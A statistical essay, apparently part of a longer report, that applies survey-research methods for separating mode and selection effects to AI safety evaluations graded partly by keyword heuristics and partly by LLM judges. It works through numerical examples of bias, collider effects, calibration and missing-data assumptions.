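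In the running example, the judge would flag about 6.5 of a random sample of 98 refusals. Scaled up to all 490, that adds 32.5 harmful labels and raises the rate from 17.75% back to the judge's 21%. But only 8.5 of those 32.5 would be truly harmful, because most of an LLM judge's flags on real refusals are false alarms. People should therefore read the six or seven flagged refusals in the sample, which takes only minutes.

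## How do survey researchers separate how people were asked from who was asked?

Survey research is a closer comparison for mixed grading in general than medicine is. A mixed-mode survey asks people the same questions in more than one way, such as online, by telephone and face to face. Survey organisations do this to save money and to reach people who would ignore one kind of invitation.

Suppose 16% of web respondents say they smoke, compared with 26% of people interviewed at home. The group interviewed at home may contain more smokers, which would be a selection effect. Or the same people might answer differently depending on the survey mode, which would be a measurement effect. A harm rate that combines keyword and LLM graders has the same problem, with graders in place of survey modes and model responses in place of people.

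### Why answers differ by mode

People tend to present themselves well to an interviewer, so they admit to fewer embarrassing things. Someone who hears a list of options may pick the last one because it is the easiest to remember, while someone who reads the list can look at it again. An interviewer can also explain a confusing question or keep a bored respondent going. *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (Tomova, Silverwood and Wright, 2026), a review of experiments, found large effects more often when the modes differed in how involved the interviewer was or in whether people read or heard the questions, and when the topic was sensitive.

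For *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), Pew Research Center randomly assigned American panel members who normally answered online to take a survey by web or telephone, and 3,003 completed it. Across 60 questions, the two groups' answers differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, with differences ranging from 0 to 18. The largest difference was on family life, where 62% of phone respondents said they were "very satisfied", compared with 44% of web respondents.

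The survey mode also changed comparisons between groups. On the phone, 23% of non-white and 21% of white respondents said cost had kept them from seeing a doctor in the past year. On the web, the figures were 40% and 22%, a gap of 18 points instead of 2. Differences in refusal style can distort comparisons between models in the same way.

Even random assignment did not fully remove selection, because over a third of each group did not complete the survey, and those people differed somewhat between the web and phone groups. Among daily internet users, 36% of the web group said they were online constantly, compared with 28% of the phone group. Pew Research Center already knew how often these people used social media. The gap between web and phone was 5 points among both frequent social media users and the rest, but the web group contained more frequent users. So roughly 5 of the 8 points came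 from whether people answered by web or phone, and the other 3 came from differences in who answered.

An experiment like this can't show which mode is more accurate unless the answers can be checked against something else. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web questionnaire, and compared the graduates' answers with their academic records. Graduates who had failed a class were more likely to deny it to an interviewer than on the web. With the records, the researchers could also separate misreporting from differences in who took part, which most comparisons of modes can't do. In safety grading, careful human labels would serve the same purpose as these records.

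### Two potential answers, one of them missing

Most surveys have no such records, so researchers have to reason about answers they never collected. In *Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Survey Data Using Covariate Adjustment Models*, Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs (2014) assume that each person has two potential answers, one for each mode, and that the survey records only one of them. They then choose one mode as the benchmark and ask what the average would have been if everyone had answered in that mode.

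Let t be the share of people who answered in the benchmark mode, and a their average answer. The others gave an average answer of b in their own mode, and would have given an average of u in the benchmark mode. Then

benchmark mean = t × a + (1 − t) × u

The survey provides t, a and b, but not u. The selection effect S compares the two groups in the benchmark mode, and the measurement effect M compares the two modes for the people who did not use the benchmark:

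S = a − u

M = b − u

Subtracting b from a gives S − M. The observed gap between the groups is therefore the difference between two unknown numbers, and it can be small even when both are large.

For graders, the LLM judge is the benchmark. Take the version of the running example in which someone sends suspicious-looking responses to the judge, so that it receives 160 of the 200 harmful ones:

| Group | Harm rate by LLM judge | Harm rate by keyword heuristic |
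|---|---|---|
| 500 responses sent to the judge | a = 30.6% | not counted |
| 500 responses sent to the heuristic | u = 11.4%, unobserved | b = 44.4% |

Here S is 30.6 − 11.4 = 19.2 points and M is 44.4 − 11.4 = 33.0 points, but the visible gap is only −13.8 points. The gap also has the wrong sign, since the heuristic's group appears more harmful even though the judge's group contains four times as many harmful responses.

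An analyst who assumed that the two groups were alike would set u to 30.6% and report the same all-LLM rate. An analyst who assumed that the two graders were alike would set u to 44.4% and report 37.5%. The correct figure is 21%, but an analyst couldn't tell that from the two observed rates alone.

The mixed rate uses b where it should use u, so it is too high by (1 − t) × M, or 16.5 points here. This restates the bias identity from the third section. S doesn't appear in it, but assignment still affects the bias because it determines which responses M is averaged over.

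Large effects of opposite sign also occur in real surveys. The smoking figures of 16% and 26% come from the 2017 Dutch Health Survey, which invites people to answer online and then sends interviewers to those who don't. To separate the effect of how people were asked from the effect of who was asked, Schouten, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) re-interviewed people who had answered online, asking them the same questions face to face (*Decomposition of mode-specific measurement biases and selection biases in health statistics*). The third column below gives the gap between the two groups in 2017, the fourth gives the change when the same kind of people answered face to face instead of online, and the last gives the remainder, which is attributed to selection.

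| Statistic | Web and face-to-face groups | Visible gap | Measurement effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 16% and 26% | +10 | −0.6 | about +11 |
| Use of non-prescribed medicine | 36% and 45% | +9 | +15.2 | about −6 |
| Good or very good health | 79% and 81% | +2 | +5.8 | about −4 |
| Psychological distress | 11% and 9% | −2 | −5.4 | about +3 |

The remainders are rough because the repeat interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, covered population groups that make up about half of the usual sample, and have standard errors of one to two points. Still, they suggest that the smoking gap comes almost entirely from selection. The two groups' ratings of their own health are nearly the same only because interviewers reach people who are less healthy but who describe their health more favourably in an interview than they would online.

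### The back-door and front-door models

Without repeat interviews, u has to come from assumptions. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues describe two models, both taken from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference.

The back-door model uses background variables that explain why people ended up in different modes. To estimate u, the analyst takes the benchmark group's average answer for each value of such a variable, then weights these averages by how common each value is in the other group.

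This works well for graders if the right variable is recorded. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts used a jailbreak and half were plain requests, and all 200 harmful responses came from the jailbreaks. The team sent the judge a random 400 of the 500 jailbreak responses and a random 100 of the 500 plain ones, so the judge received 160 harmful responses, as before. The judge labels 37% of the jailbreak responses and 5% of the plain ones harmful. The heuristic's group is one fifth jailbreaks and four fifths plain requests, so u is 0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 5 = 11.4%, the correct value.

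The model needs two assumptions. The first is that the background variables capture the whole selection effect, so that people with the same values differ between modes only by chance. The second is that the mode doesn't affect the background variables. The second is easy to satisfy with graders, because the prompt and the model are fixed before anyone grades the response. The first is harder to satisfy. If someone had picked out suspicious-looking responses by eye, regardless of prompt type, the same calculation would have given 30.6% for u, nearly three times the correct value.

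The front-door model instead uses a variable that explains why the mode changes the answer. The analyst averages the non-benchmark group's answers at each value of that variable, then weights these averages by how common each value is in the benchmark group. The variable must account for the entire measurement effect, and only the mode may cause the two groups to differ on it.

It is hard to think of a suitable variable for graders. One candidate is whether the grader classified the response as a refusal, since much of the disagreement between keyword heuristics and LLM judges arises at that step. But the classification also depends on whether the response really is a refusal, and the two groups may well contain different shares of refusals, which would violate the second requirement.

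Nobody can test either pair of assumptions on the survey's own data, because both concern answers that nobody gave. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues show how much this matters by applying both models to a 2004 survey of what people in Flanders thought about surveys. Researchers mailed a questionnaire to 960 people, and interviewers then visited those who hadn't replied, which raised the response rate from 47% to 63%.

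The researchers expected people who needed a visit to have lower opinions of surveys, and everyone to sound more positive in front of an interviewer. Their back-door variables were age, gender, education, employment, household size and whether the person had an email address. Their front-door variable was whether people had found the questions pleasant to answer.

The two models gave measurement effects in opposite directions. Responses to the statement "I do not like participating in surveys" were scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable to surveys. The front-door model estimated that the postal respondents would have scored 0.23 points higher face to face, while the back-door model estimated that they would have scored 0.18 points lower, though the latter estimate was not statistically significant. The front-door model also gave a large selection effect, with postal respondents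 0.57 points more favourable than the others when measured face to face. The back-door estimate of this effect was 0.16 points and also not significant.

Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues blame the choice of variables rather than the models. They think the front-door variable did better, because its results matched their expectations. Their criticism of the back-door variables is convincing, since these had almost no relationship with people's opinions of surveys and so could hardly explain a selection effect on those opinions. Their support for the front-door results is weaker, because people who ignored three mailings probably enjoy surveys less in any mode, so the two groups would differ on the front-door variable for a reason other than the mode.

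In grading, the prompt source and model name are like age and gender in that survey. They are easy to record and the grader can't affect them, but they may not explain why a particular response went to the judge.

### Why controlling for the grader can backfire

A simpler remedy is to add the mode to the analysis as a control variable, or to compare people only with others who answered in the same mode. In a leaderboard, this would mean regressing the harm label on the model while controlling for the grader. According to Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025) in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, controlling for the mode removes the distortion if the mode affects the answers but is unrelated to who answers. They add that it can create a new bias if the mode also depends on what the study is measuring.

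The reason is that the mode may be a collider, a variable that two others both affect. *Handling survey mode effects* (Silverwood, Wright and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Hollywood stars. Suppose talent and good looks are unrelated in the general population, but either can make someone a star. Among stars, the less good-looking ones will then tend to be more talented, because they are more likely to have become stars through talent. Looking only at stars creates a relationship that doesn't exist in the population, which is called collider bias.

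Grader assignment is a collider when it depends on both the model and the harmfulness of the response. Suppose models A and B behave identically, and each gives 1,000 responses like those in the running example. The judge grades all of A's responses. For B, someone sends the judge 500 suspicious-looking responses, including 160 of the 200 harmful ones, and the heuristic grades the other 500. The table gives the results with the usual heuristic, which has a 40% false positive rate, and with a more accurate one, which has a 5% rate.

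| | Usual heuristic | More accurate heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, all graded by the judge | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Model B, the judge's 500 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Model B, the heuristic's 500 | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| B minus A, no control | 16.5 points | 0.4 points |
| B minus A, controlling for grader | 9.6 points | 9.6 points |

The true difference between A and B is zero. Controlling for the grader reduces the error when the usual heuristic is used, but leaves more than half of it. With the more accurate heuristic, the same control turns a nearly correct comparison into a false difference of almost ten points. The regression can compare A and B only on responses that the judge graded, and B's responses mostly reached the judge because they looked harmful.

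In a strict cascade, controlling for the grader can reverse the order of two models. The terse and verbose models from the third section are equally harmful, but the cascade scores them at 16.6% and 19.0%, so the terse model looks slightly safer. Among the responses that reach the judge, the rates are 61% for the terse model and 25% for the verbose one, because the keyword filter has removed most of the terse model's refusals. An ordinary linear regression that controls for the grader would make the terse model look about 19 points more harmful.

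Controlling for the grader is safe if the analyst also accounts for everything that links grader assignment to harm. Suppose the type of prompt had determined which of B's responses went to the judge, as in the back-door example. Comparing A and B within each type would then give 37% for both on jailbreaks and 5% for both on plain requests. But Tomova and colleagues warn that no set of background variables can correct the comparison when the outcome determines the survey mode. In that case, they recommend using outside information about the size of the measurement effect, ideally from people who answered in both modes.

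Survey researchers have some evidence that the danger is often small in practice. In simulations for *When, and how much, might effect estimates be biased?* (Tomova, Silverwood and Wright, 2026), controlling for mode under strong selection caused substantial bias and sometimes reversed the sign of an estimate. The bias was worse when the sample was split equally between the modes. But in real data on people born in Britain in 1958, controlling for mode hardly changed the results. A randomised experiment with web, video and in-person interviews (Wright, Tomova and colleagues, 2026) found that all the mode effects were below 0.3 standard deviations, and that relationships between variables changed by only 0.004 standard deviations on average.

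That reassurance doesn't apply to graders. In the running example, the heuristic's 51% and the judge's 21% differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation, more than twice the largest effect in that experiment. Selection can also be stronger, because a cascade assigns every response by its keyword label, while a person's health or opinions only make them more likely to answer in one mode.

### Where the analogy fails

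The biggest difference between surveys and grading is that a stored response stays the same however many times someone grades it, while nobody can interview the same person twice under identical conditions. In the Dutch repeat interviews, only 47% of the people approached took part again. Schouten and colleagues had to assume that the first interview didn't influence the second, that the people who dropped out wouldn't have shown a different measurement effect, and that nobody's health had changed in the four to eight weeks between. They checked some of these assumptions by asking a second group to repeat the web survey, but still expected the assumptions to fail to some extent.

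Regrading responses to a safety test avoids three problems with interviewing people twice: they may remember their first answers, decline the second interview or change their behavior in between. In the example with 160 harmful responses, finding the missing u would take 500 calls to the judge. The judge would flag about 57 of the 500 responses, or 11.4%, and S and M could then be calculated by subtraction, without a back-door or front-door assumption. Grading a random sample of the 500 would give an estimate with fewer calls.

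An evaluator can also apply the keyword rules to the responses that the judge graded, a check that surveys lack and that comes at no extra cost. In the example, the heuristic would flag 57.6% of the judge's group and 44.4% of its own. Since the same grader produced both figures, the 13.2-point difference can only come from the responses, so the groups must differ. This difference isn't the same as S, which is 19.2 points by the judge's standard. Equal figures wouldn't prove that the groups are alike, because the heuristic might miss differences that the judge would detect.

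Surveys and graders are also mixed for different reasons. A mixed-mode survey is meant to have a selection effect. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues point out that if interviewers reached the same kind of people as the web questionnaire, the survey could use one mode and lose nothing. A second grader can lower costs and, in a cascade, catch the other grader's mistakes, but it doesn't add responses that would otherwise be missing.

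Filling in the missing verdicts works only if the second grading uses the same judge as the first. Zhang's experiment showed how far a new prompt alone can move a harm rate, so verdicts from a new prompt or a newer judge model would in effect add a third grader to the dataset. The team must also have kept the full text of the responses. In some attacks, as in one of the experiments by Davis and colleagues, the judge's scores guide the next attempt, so the grader influences what the model writes, much as an interviewer influences a respondent. Re-grading the stored text can't show what the model would have written under a different judge.

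## Which survey adjustments work, and would they work for graders?

Running the same judge over every stored response would make adjustment unnecessary, but the provider may have retired the judge model, or the team may have kept the labels and deleted the text. Survey researchers can rarely collect their answers again, and they have several ways to adjust the ones they have. Most estimate what people would have said in a benchmark mode, while calibration keeps the error steady without removing it.

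### Regression and imputation

Regression adjustment starts with the equation

answer = background effects + γ × m + error

where m is 0 for the benchmark mode and 1 for the other mode, and the background effects cover characteristics such as age. The coefficient γ is the estimated mode effect, and the analyst subtracts it from every answer given in the other mode.

Kolenikov and Kennedy, in *Mode Effect Analysis and Adjustment in a Split-Sample Mixed-Mode Web/CATI Survey*, tried this on the Portraits of American Life Study, which had about 1,420 respondents in 2012. Most people received a web questionnaire, and interviewers phoned those who didn't complete it. The survey also assigned a random 13% of the sample to the telephone from the start, so the estimate of γ didn't have to rely on which mode people chose. The web served as the benchmark because web respondents have no interviewer to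 impress.

The researchers compared 1,102 web respondents with 93 people from the phone-only group. Answers to 19 of the 297 questions differed significantly between the modes. Three of those questions had too many missing answers, and only four of the other 16 still differed after the researchers controlled for demographics. The last four columns give estimates for the whole survey.

| Item | Web | Phone-only group | Unadjusted | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Imputation |
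|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped close family in past year | 76.2% | 92.6% | 77.1% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| Helped neighbours in past year | 36.0% | 59.8% | 38.8% | 35.4% | 36.6% | 35.7% |
| Financial crisis in past five years | 34.9% | 14.2% | 32.9% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| Number of people they feel close to | 6.5 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 6.6 | – | – |

Linear regression can turn an individual's yes-or-no answer into 0.84, which is fine for computing an average but isn't a usable answer. Logistic regression replaces everyone's answer with a predicted probability of saying "yes" on the web. The imputation method assumes that each person has a hidden tendency to say "yes". It draws a value of that tendency that fits the actual answer, subtracts the mode effect, and checks whether the answer would still be "yes". The analyst repeats this 20 times and combines the results.

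These methods disagree most about the people who ignored the web questionnaire and then answered by phone. Of this group, 75.3% said they had helped family, almost the same share as among web respondents. But answering by phone raises this figure by around 16 points, so fewer of them had probably helped than the web respondents. Linear regression estimates that 58.4% of them had helped, and imputation estimates 60.2%. Logistic regression estimates 77.2%, because it discards their answers and predicts from demographics alone.

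Kolenikov and Kennedy preferred imputation because it moved the estimates in the expected direction and made the standard errors larger, as an uncertain correction should. The correction changed the estimates by about 6% and raised their standard errors by about 20% (Kolenikov 2014, *Do-it-yourself multiple imputation*). No records existed to show whether the corrected estimates were closer to the truth. Random assignment also didn't make the groups fully comparable, because people still chose whether to respond. Only 22% of the phone-only respondents were under 40, compared with 44% of the web respondents.

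*How Hard Is it to Remove Mode Effects in Multimode Surveys?*, by Jans, ZuWallack and colleagues, compared ordinary demographic weighting with logistic regression and two kinds of imputation. It found little difference between the methods on three health measures. The data came from a 2017 New York City health survey with 1,433 telephone interviews and 902 questionnaires that people filled in by mail or online. Telephone interviews were the benchmark because the city had long used them for its annual survey.

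| Method | Limited functioning | Poor mental health | Fair or poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting only | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Regression | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Standard imputation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hidden-tendency imputation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The figures are root mean squared errors in percentage points, which combine bias and random variation. Regression did best on all three measures, though by very little. The test is flawed because it counts any distance from the telephone estimate as bias. The mail and web questionnaires went to a separate sample of addresses, partly to reach people the telephone survey missed. A method that preserved a real difference between those people and the telephone respondents would score worse.

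In the version of the running example where the judge receives 400 of the 500 jailbreak responses and 100 of the 500 plain ones, the heuristic's harm rate exceeds the judge's by 25 points on jailbreaks and 35 on plain requests. A linear regression on prompt type and grader averages these gaps into a single γ of 30 points, which lowers the mixed rate from 37.5% to 22.5%. If γ can differ by prompt type, the regression gives 21%, which equals the all-LLM rate.

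This works because prompt type fully explains the assignment. If someone had picked out the suspicious-looking responses by eye, γ would be only 13.8 points and the adjusted rate would be 30.6%. The regression would attribute part of the judge's higher harm rate to strictness, when in fact the judge's group contains more harm.

When γ is positive, hidden-tendency imputation can change a keyword label from "harmful" to "not harmful" but never the reverse, so it can't correct a "not harmful" label on a response that apologises and then complies. The overall rate may still be right, but the adjusted labels would be a poor guide to which responses are harmful.

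More informative covariates should help, but perhaps not enough. In *Impact Of Variable Selection on Mode Effect Adjustment for A Longitudinal Study*, Zhu and Yan (2022) applied regression adjustment to tobacco use among more than 14,000 adults, three quarters of whom answered by phone and the rest privately on a computer. Adding each person's answer from the previous round raised a measure of the model's fit for cigarette smoking from 0.15 to 0.50. The gap between modes narrowed, but the overall estimates barely moved. Without random assignment to modes, nobody can tell how much of the gap the adjustment should have removed.

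### One correction for every hospital, or every model

Kolenikov and Kennedy found only one American federal or academic survey that had built a mode adjustment into its official estimates. This was HCAHPS, which asks hospital patients about their care. Hospitals can survey patients by mail, telephone, mail followed by telephone, or an automated voice system. The survey's statisticians estimated the mode effects from a randomised experiment, using a linear regression that allowed for differences between the patients who answered in each mode. Subtracting those effects makes results comparable between hospitals that used different modes.

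HCAHPS compares hospitals much as a safety leaderboard compares models. Evaluators could copy its adjustment by running both graders on one set of responses, measuring the average gap between their labels, and subtracting that gap from leaderboard scores based on keyword labels. They wouldn't need to randomise, because both graders can label the same response.

However, a single correction assumes that the mode effect is the same in every hospital. The corresponding assumption for keyword graders, that the effect is the same for every model, is badly wrong. In the running example, the terse and verbose models score 24% and 48% when the judge labels a random half of each model's responses. The average label gap is 30 points, so the correction takes 15 points off each model. The corrected rates are 9% and 33%, still 24 points apart, although the judge would have given both models 21% if it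 had labeled every response.

Subtracting an average correction from a model's keyword success rate can give an impossible result. Across the dual-graded responses in the Failure-First corpus, LLM judges overturned a keyword verdict of COMPLIANCE in 53% of cases. The keyword success rate for Anthropic's models was 27%, so subtracting 53 percentage points would give them a success rate of minus 26%. A usable correction would have to come from dual-graded responses for each model separately, and probably for each type of attack.

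### A Bayesian regression for AI graders

Regression models of grader effects already exist in AI evaluation. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, set out a family of them. Most of the examples use scores from 1 to 10, but the same approach works for yes-or-no labels, where the basic version would be

log-odds of a "harmful" label = baseline + grader effect + model effect

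The analysis is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for each effect, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow that range. The analysis can also include terms for a grader favouring a particular model, for question difficulty, or for variation among graders within two groups, human and automated.

All the demonstrations use simulated data. In one, a researcher and an automated grader both score 100 responses from two models to the same 50 questions. The regression shows that the automated grader is stricter and that one model is better. In another, the graders agree less than they would by chance. Removing each grader's average strictness raises agreement substantially, which shows that most of the disagreement came from a consistent difference in strictness. An ordinary agreement statistic can't distinguish such a difference from random noise.

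The framework doesn't model how responses are assigned to graders. This doesn't matter when every grader scores every response, as in most of the examples. In a mixed dataset with one label per response, the estimated grader effect would also include any selection effect that the covariates don't explain. An analyst can add prompt type or date to the equation, but has to know that they determined the assignment.

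Suppose two models behave identically, but the judge labels all of model A's responses and the heuristic labels all of model B's. The measured harm rates are 21% for A and 51% for B. These labels can't separate the grader effect from the model effect. With equal priors like those in *Skewed Score*, the regression would split the difference evenly between the two effects, giving a central estimate of about 34% for B's rate under the judge. The 95% range would be roughly 3% to 89%, so the analyst would at least see that the data can't separate the two effects.

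Assigning graders by harm is more dangerous because the range would be narrow. In the previous section's comparison of two identical models, controlling for the grader created a false difference of almost ten points. The Bayesian version would reproduce that difference, and more responses would only make the analyst more confident in it.

### Keeping the mix constant

Calibration avoids estimating the mode effect at all. Buelens and van den Brakel (2013), in *Measurement error calibration in mixed-mode sample surveys*, start from the observation that the measurement bias in an average is

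bias = (share answering in mode 1 × error of mode 1) + (share answering in mode 2 × error of mode 2)

If the share of respondents using each survey mode changes from year to year, the bias changes too and looks like a trend. One remedy is to weight the respondents so that each mode has the same share every year, while also weighting for age, region and other characteristics. The bias then cancels out of year-to-year differences, as long as each mode's error stays the same.

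In the simulation, the true average was 25 and one of two modes added 5 to every answer. The share of the sample approached in each mode ranged from 10% to 90%. With weights that fixed the split of responses between the modes at 50/50, the estimate stayed close to 27.5 throughout, about 2.5 too high. When the characteristic that explained who responded in which mode was left out, the estimate was still fairly stable but had an additional bias.

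Buelens and van den Brakel applied the method to the Dutch crime survey. In 2009 and 2011, many municipalities paid for larger local samples, which relied heavily on web questionnaires. The weighted share of answers given to an interviewer fell from 41% in 2008 to 26% in 2009, then rose to 36% in 2010. Buelens and van den Brakel fixed this share at 40% in every police district. The table compares the survey's year-on-year changes with and without this step.

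| Measure | Period | Ordinary weights | Fixed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who sometimes feel unsafe | 2008–09 | +7.0% | +1.4% |
| Victims of crime | 2008–09 | +5.0% | +2.9% |
| Victims of crime | 2009–10 | −6.7% | −5.3% |
| Offences per 100 people | 2008–09 | +9.2% | +5.5% |
| Offences per 100 people | 2009–10 | −12.5% | −10.4% |

Police records showed offences falling throughout, so the survey's rise in 2009 was probably false. Calibrating the survey to a fixed mix of modes removed about two fifths of the rise. The rest may have come from recent victims being more willing to answer a crime survey, which a fixed mix can't correct. Statistics Netherlands still published the calibrated figures, which was reasonable because the uncalibrated ones were almost certainly worse.

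The 40% interviewer share was arbitrary, so the results could be checked using other shares. With shares between 20% and 50%, the fall in victims from 2009 to 2010 ranged only from 6.1% to 5.0%. The rise in people feeling unsafe ranged from 3.1% to 1.4%, and was significant only at the most extreme setting. Buelens and van den Brakel took this as a sign that the weights hadn't removed all the selection for that question.

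For graders, calibration would mean weighting the responses so that LLM-graded ones make up the same share for every model or date. The two identical models from the third section had random coverage of 90% and 30%, and mixed rates of 24% and 42%. If LLM-graded responses are weighted to make up half of each model's total, both rates become 36%. The false trend in the backlog example also disappears, because the rates for spring, summer and autumn all become 36%. That is still 15 points above the judge's 21%, so these figures could support a comparison but not a statement about how often the models cause harm.

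Calibration fails if the heuristic's error differs between models. The terse and verbose models already have equal coverage, so weighting leaves them at 24% and 48%. Calibration also fails to restore the size of a real trend, because the heuristic's average error grows as a model becomes safer. Weighting cannot help at all if one grader is missing. *Experiences with mixed-mode surveys in times of COVID-19 at Statistics Netherlands* (van Berkel, van den Brakel and colleagues, 2024) describes how the pandemic suddenly stopped face-to-face interviews in the Netherlands. With no face-to-face answers from such a period, weighting cannot restore their usual share. The AdvBench results in the Failure-First corpus have the same problem, because none of them had an LLM verdict.

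In a strict cascade, calibration would erase real differences between models. Suppose the keyword filter passes 20% of one model's responses to the judge and 50% of another's, and the judge labels 40% of what it receives harmful in both cases. The cascade's harm rates are then 8% and 20%. If an analyst reweights both models' responses so that judged responses make up 35% of each total, both rates become 14%. The difference disappears because the weighting equalizes the share of responses that reaches the judge, which reflects how often each model refuses.

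Calibration can agree with another adjustment method and still be wrong if both rely on the same false assumption. *Estimating unemployment levels using a mix of three interview modes* (Buelens and van den Brakel, 2016) compared calibration with a regression method on 36 months of the Dutch Labour Force Survey. The regression method corrects answers towards each mode and then combines the results in the same proportions. The two methods gave almost identical unemployment figures. This was expected, because both assume that the background variables fully explain who answers in which mode, and the researchers proved that the methods give nearly the same results under that assumption.

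The regression results also depended on the benchmark. Correcting all responses towards the telephone gave a noticeably lower unemployment estimate than correcting them towards the web or face-to-face interviews. The researchers acknowledge that the true figure could lie anywhere in that range, or outside it.

### Asking the same people twice

Measuring the same people more than once replaces some of these assumptions with data. In 2011, Statistics Netherlands randomly assigned people in its crime survey to web, paper, telephone or face-to-face questionnaires, then had interviewers follow up the whole sample (Buelens, van der Laan and colleagues, 2012, *Disentangling mode-specific selection and measurement bias in social surveys*).

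When some people answer a survey in both modes, several formulas can use their paired answers to correct for measurement bias. Klausch, Schouten and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed-mode surveys using re-interview data*, simulated six of these formulas under 1,800 combinations of selection and measurement effects. In each simulated survey, about 375 people who had answered in the first mode answered again in the second.

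Ordinary regression, which predicts a person's benchmark answer from the other answer, did badly when the first mode was the benchmark. Random errors in the other answer make the slope too shallow, so the method underestimates how much the two groups differ. Inverse regression, which predicts the other answer from the benchmark answer and then inverts the slope, was the most reliable of the six methods. Its typical error was below 10% of the true average when the correlation between the two answers was above 0.5, and below 5% when the correlation was above 0.7. Ordinary regression, propensity weighting and multiple imputation generally needed a correlation above 0.9 to get below 10%.

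For graders, running the keyword rules on everything the judge graded can provide the double answers. In the example where the judge received 500 suspicious-looking responses, the keyword rules flag h = 57.6% of them and the judge flags l = 30.6%. The keyword rules flag b = 44.4% of the other 500, and the rate u at which the judge would flag them is unknown. If the two graders' errors are independent among harmful responses and among harmless ones, four of the formulas give the following estimates.

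| Method | Formula for u | Estimate of u | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | b | 44.4% | 37.5% |
| Fixed difference | b − (h − l) | 17.4% | 24.0% |
| Ratio | b × l / h | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary regression | l + 0.39 × (b − h) | 25.4% | 28.0% |
| Inverse regression | l + (b − h) / 0.45 | 1.3% | 16.0% |
| Correct value | – | 11.4% | 21.0% |

Every method improves on the unadjusted rate, but none comes within two percentage points of the correct rate. The method that performed best in the simulation ranks second here, behind the simple fixed difference, and overcorrects badly. Klausch and colleagues assume that the benchmark has no errors, but the judge used as the benchmark here misses 15% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Inverse regression attributes those errors to the heuristic as well. With a perfect judge, it would have exactly recovered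 the true harm rate of 8% in the heuristic's group. The correlation between the two graders' labels is also only 0.42, below the recommended minimum.

These results depend on which group has both labels. In the table, the dual-graded responses come from the judge's group, which contains far more harm than the group that needs correcting. In the simulations where the second mode was the benchmark, the double answers came from re-interviewing people in the group that needed correcting. When those who agreed were typical of that group, even ordinary regression had almost no error.

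Survey researchers can't guarantee that a random sample of respondents will be measured both ways, because people may refuse a second interview. If the original LLM judge is still available, evaluators can guarantee this by having it grade a random sample of the responses that have only a keyword label.

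## What if an LLM verdict is missing because of what the response says?

In a mixed-grader dataset, every response with only a keyword label is missing an LLM verdict. How well an analyst can correct for the missing verdicts depends mostly on why they are missing.

The comparison with missing data isn't perfect. Tomova and colleagues object that answers given in another survey mode aren't missing, and that discarding them to impute new ones is arguably wasteful. Keyword labels are also evidence, though weak, of what the judge would have found, and most of the methods below can use them.

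### Three kinds of missing verdict

The standard classification of missing data goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examines when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) defines the three cases as used today. The examples here apply them to graders.

| Case | Whether a verdict is missing depends on | Example |
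|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | Nothing in the data, recorded or unrecorded | The judge's server drops one request in ten, whatever it contains |
| Missing at random (MAR) | Recorded data only | The judge gets a random 80% of jailbreak responses and a random 20% of plain ones |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | The missing verdict itself, even among responses with the same recorded data | The judge declines to grade responses that contain working instructions for a weapon |

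Verdicts are "missing at random" if chance alone determines which ones are missing within each group. The name is misleading because coverage can still differ greatly between groups.

Dropping the incomplete cases is generally justified only under MCAR, according to *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022). Under MAR, an analyst can compare similar cases, as in the earlier example where weighting by prompt type recovered the judge's 21%. Under MNAR, the recorded data don't determine the harm rate without further assumptions.

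Whether the gaps are MAR or MNAR also depends on what the team recorded. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) defines MAR with respect to a chosen set of variables, so the same gaps can be MAR for one set and MNAR for another. If someone sends the judge only the responses that look suspicious to them, the missing verdicts are MNAR with respect to model, prompt and keyword label. If that person had instead marked each of the 1,000 responses as suspicious or not, then chosen at random within each group which ones to send, adding the mark to the data would make the missing verdicts MAR.

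Many of these cases are less serious than they would be in a survey, because a team can often fill the gaps later by grading the stored text. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much of a model's refusing is due to its guardrail, graded its May results with one judge and later re-scored all of them with another, without querying the tested models again. The new rates therefore don't mix graders. Success rates fell under the second judge, which was stricter, but the direction of the main comparison stayed the same for every pair of model and attack.

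Re-grading may not help, though, if the judge declines every time.

### Why the recorded labels can't settle the question

In the running example with suspicious-looking responses, there are 1,000 keyword labels and 500 LLM verdicts. Among the graded responses, the judge flagged 47% of those the heuristic had labelled harmful and 8% of the others. An analyst who assumes MAR given the keyword label would apply those rates to the ungraded half and predict 127 more flags, for an overall rate of 28.0%. The judge would actually flag 57 of the ungraded responses, for an overall rate of 21%. The analyst can't detect this error from the data, because the prediction is wrong only about the missing verdicts.

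*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) shows that for any MNAR model fitted to a dataset, there is an MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models make different predictions about the missing values, so a good fit is no evidence that the verdicts are MAR.

An analyst can at least rule out MCAR here, because the earlier check showed that the heuristic flags far more of the half the judge graded than of the other half. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that MAR can be tested only if at least two variables have missing values, and that even then a test can refute MAR but never verify it. If every response has a keyword label and there is only one judge, the judge's verdict is the only variable with missing values, so MAR can't be tested.

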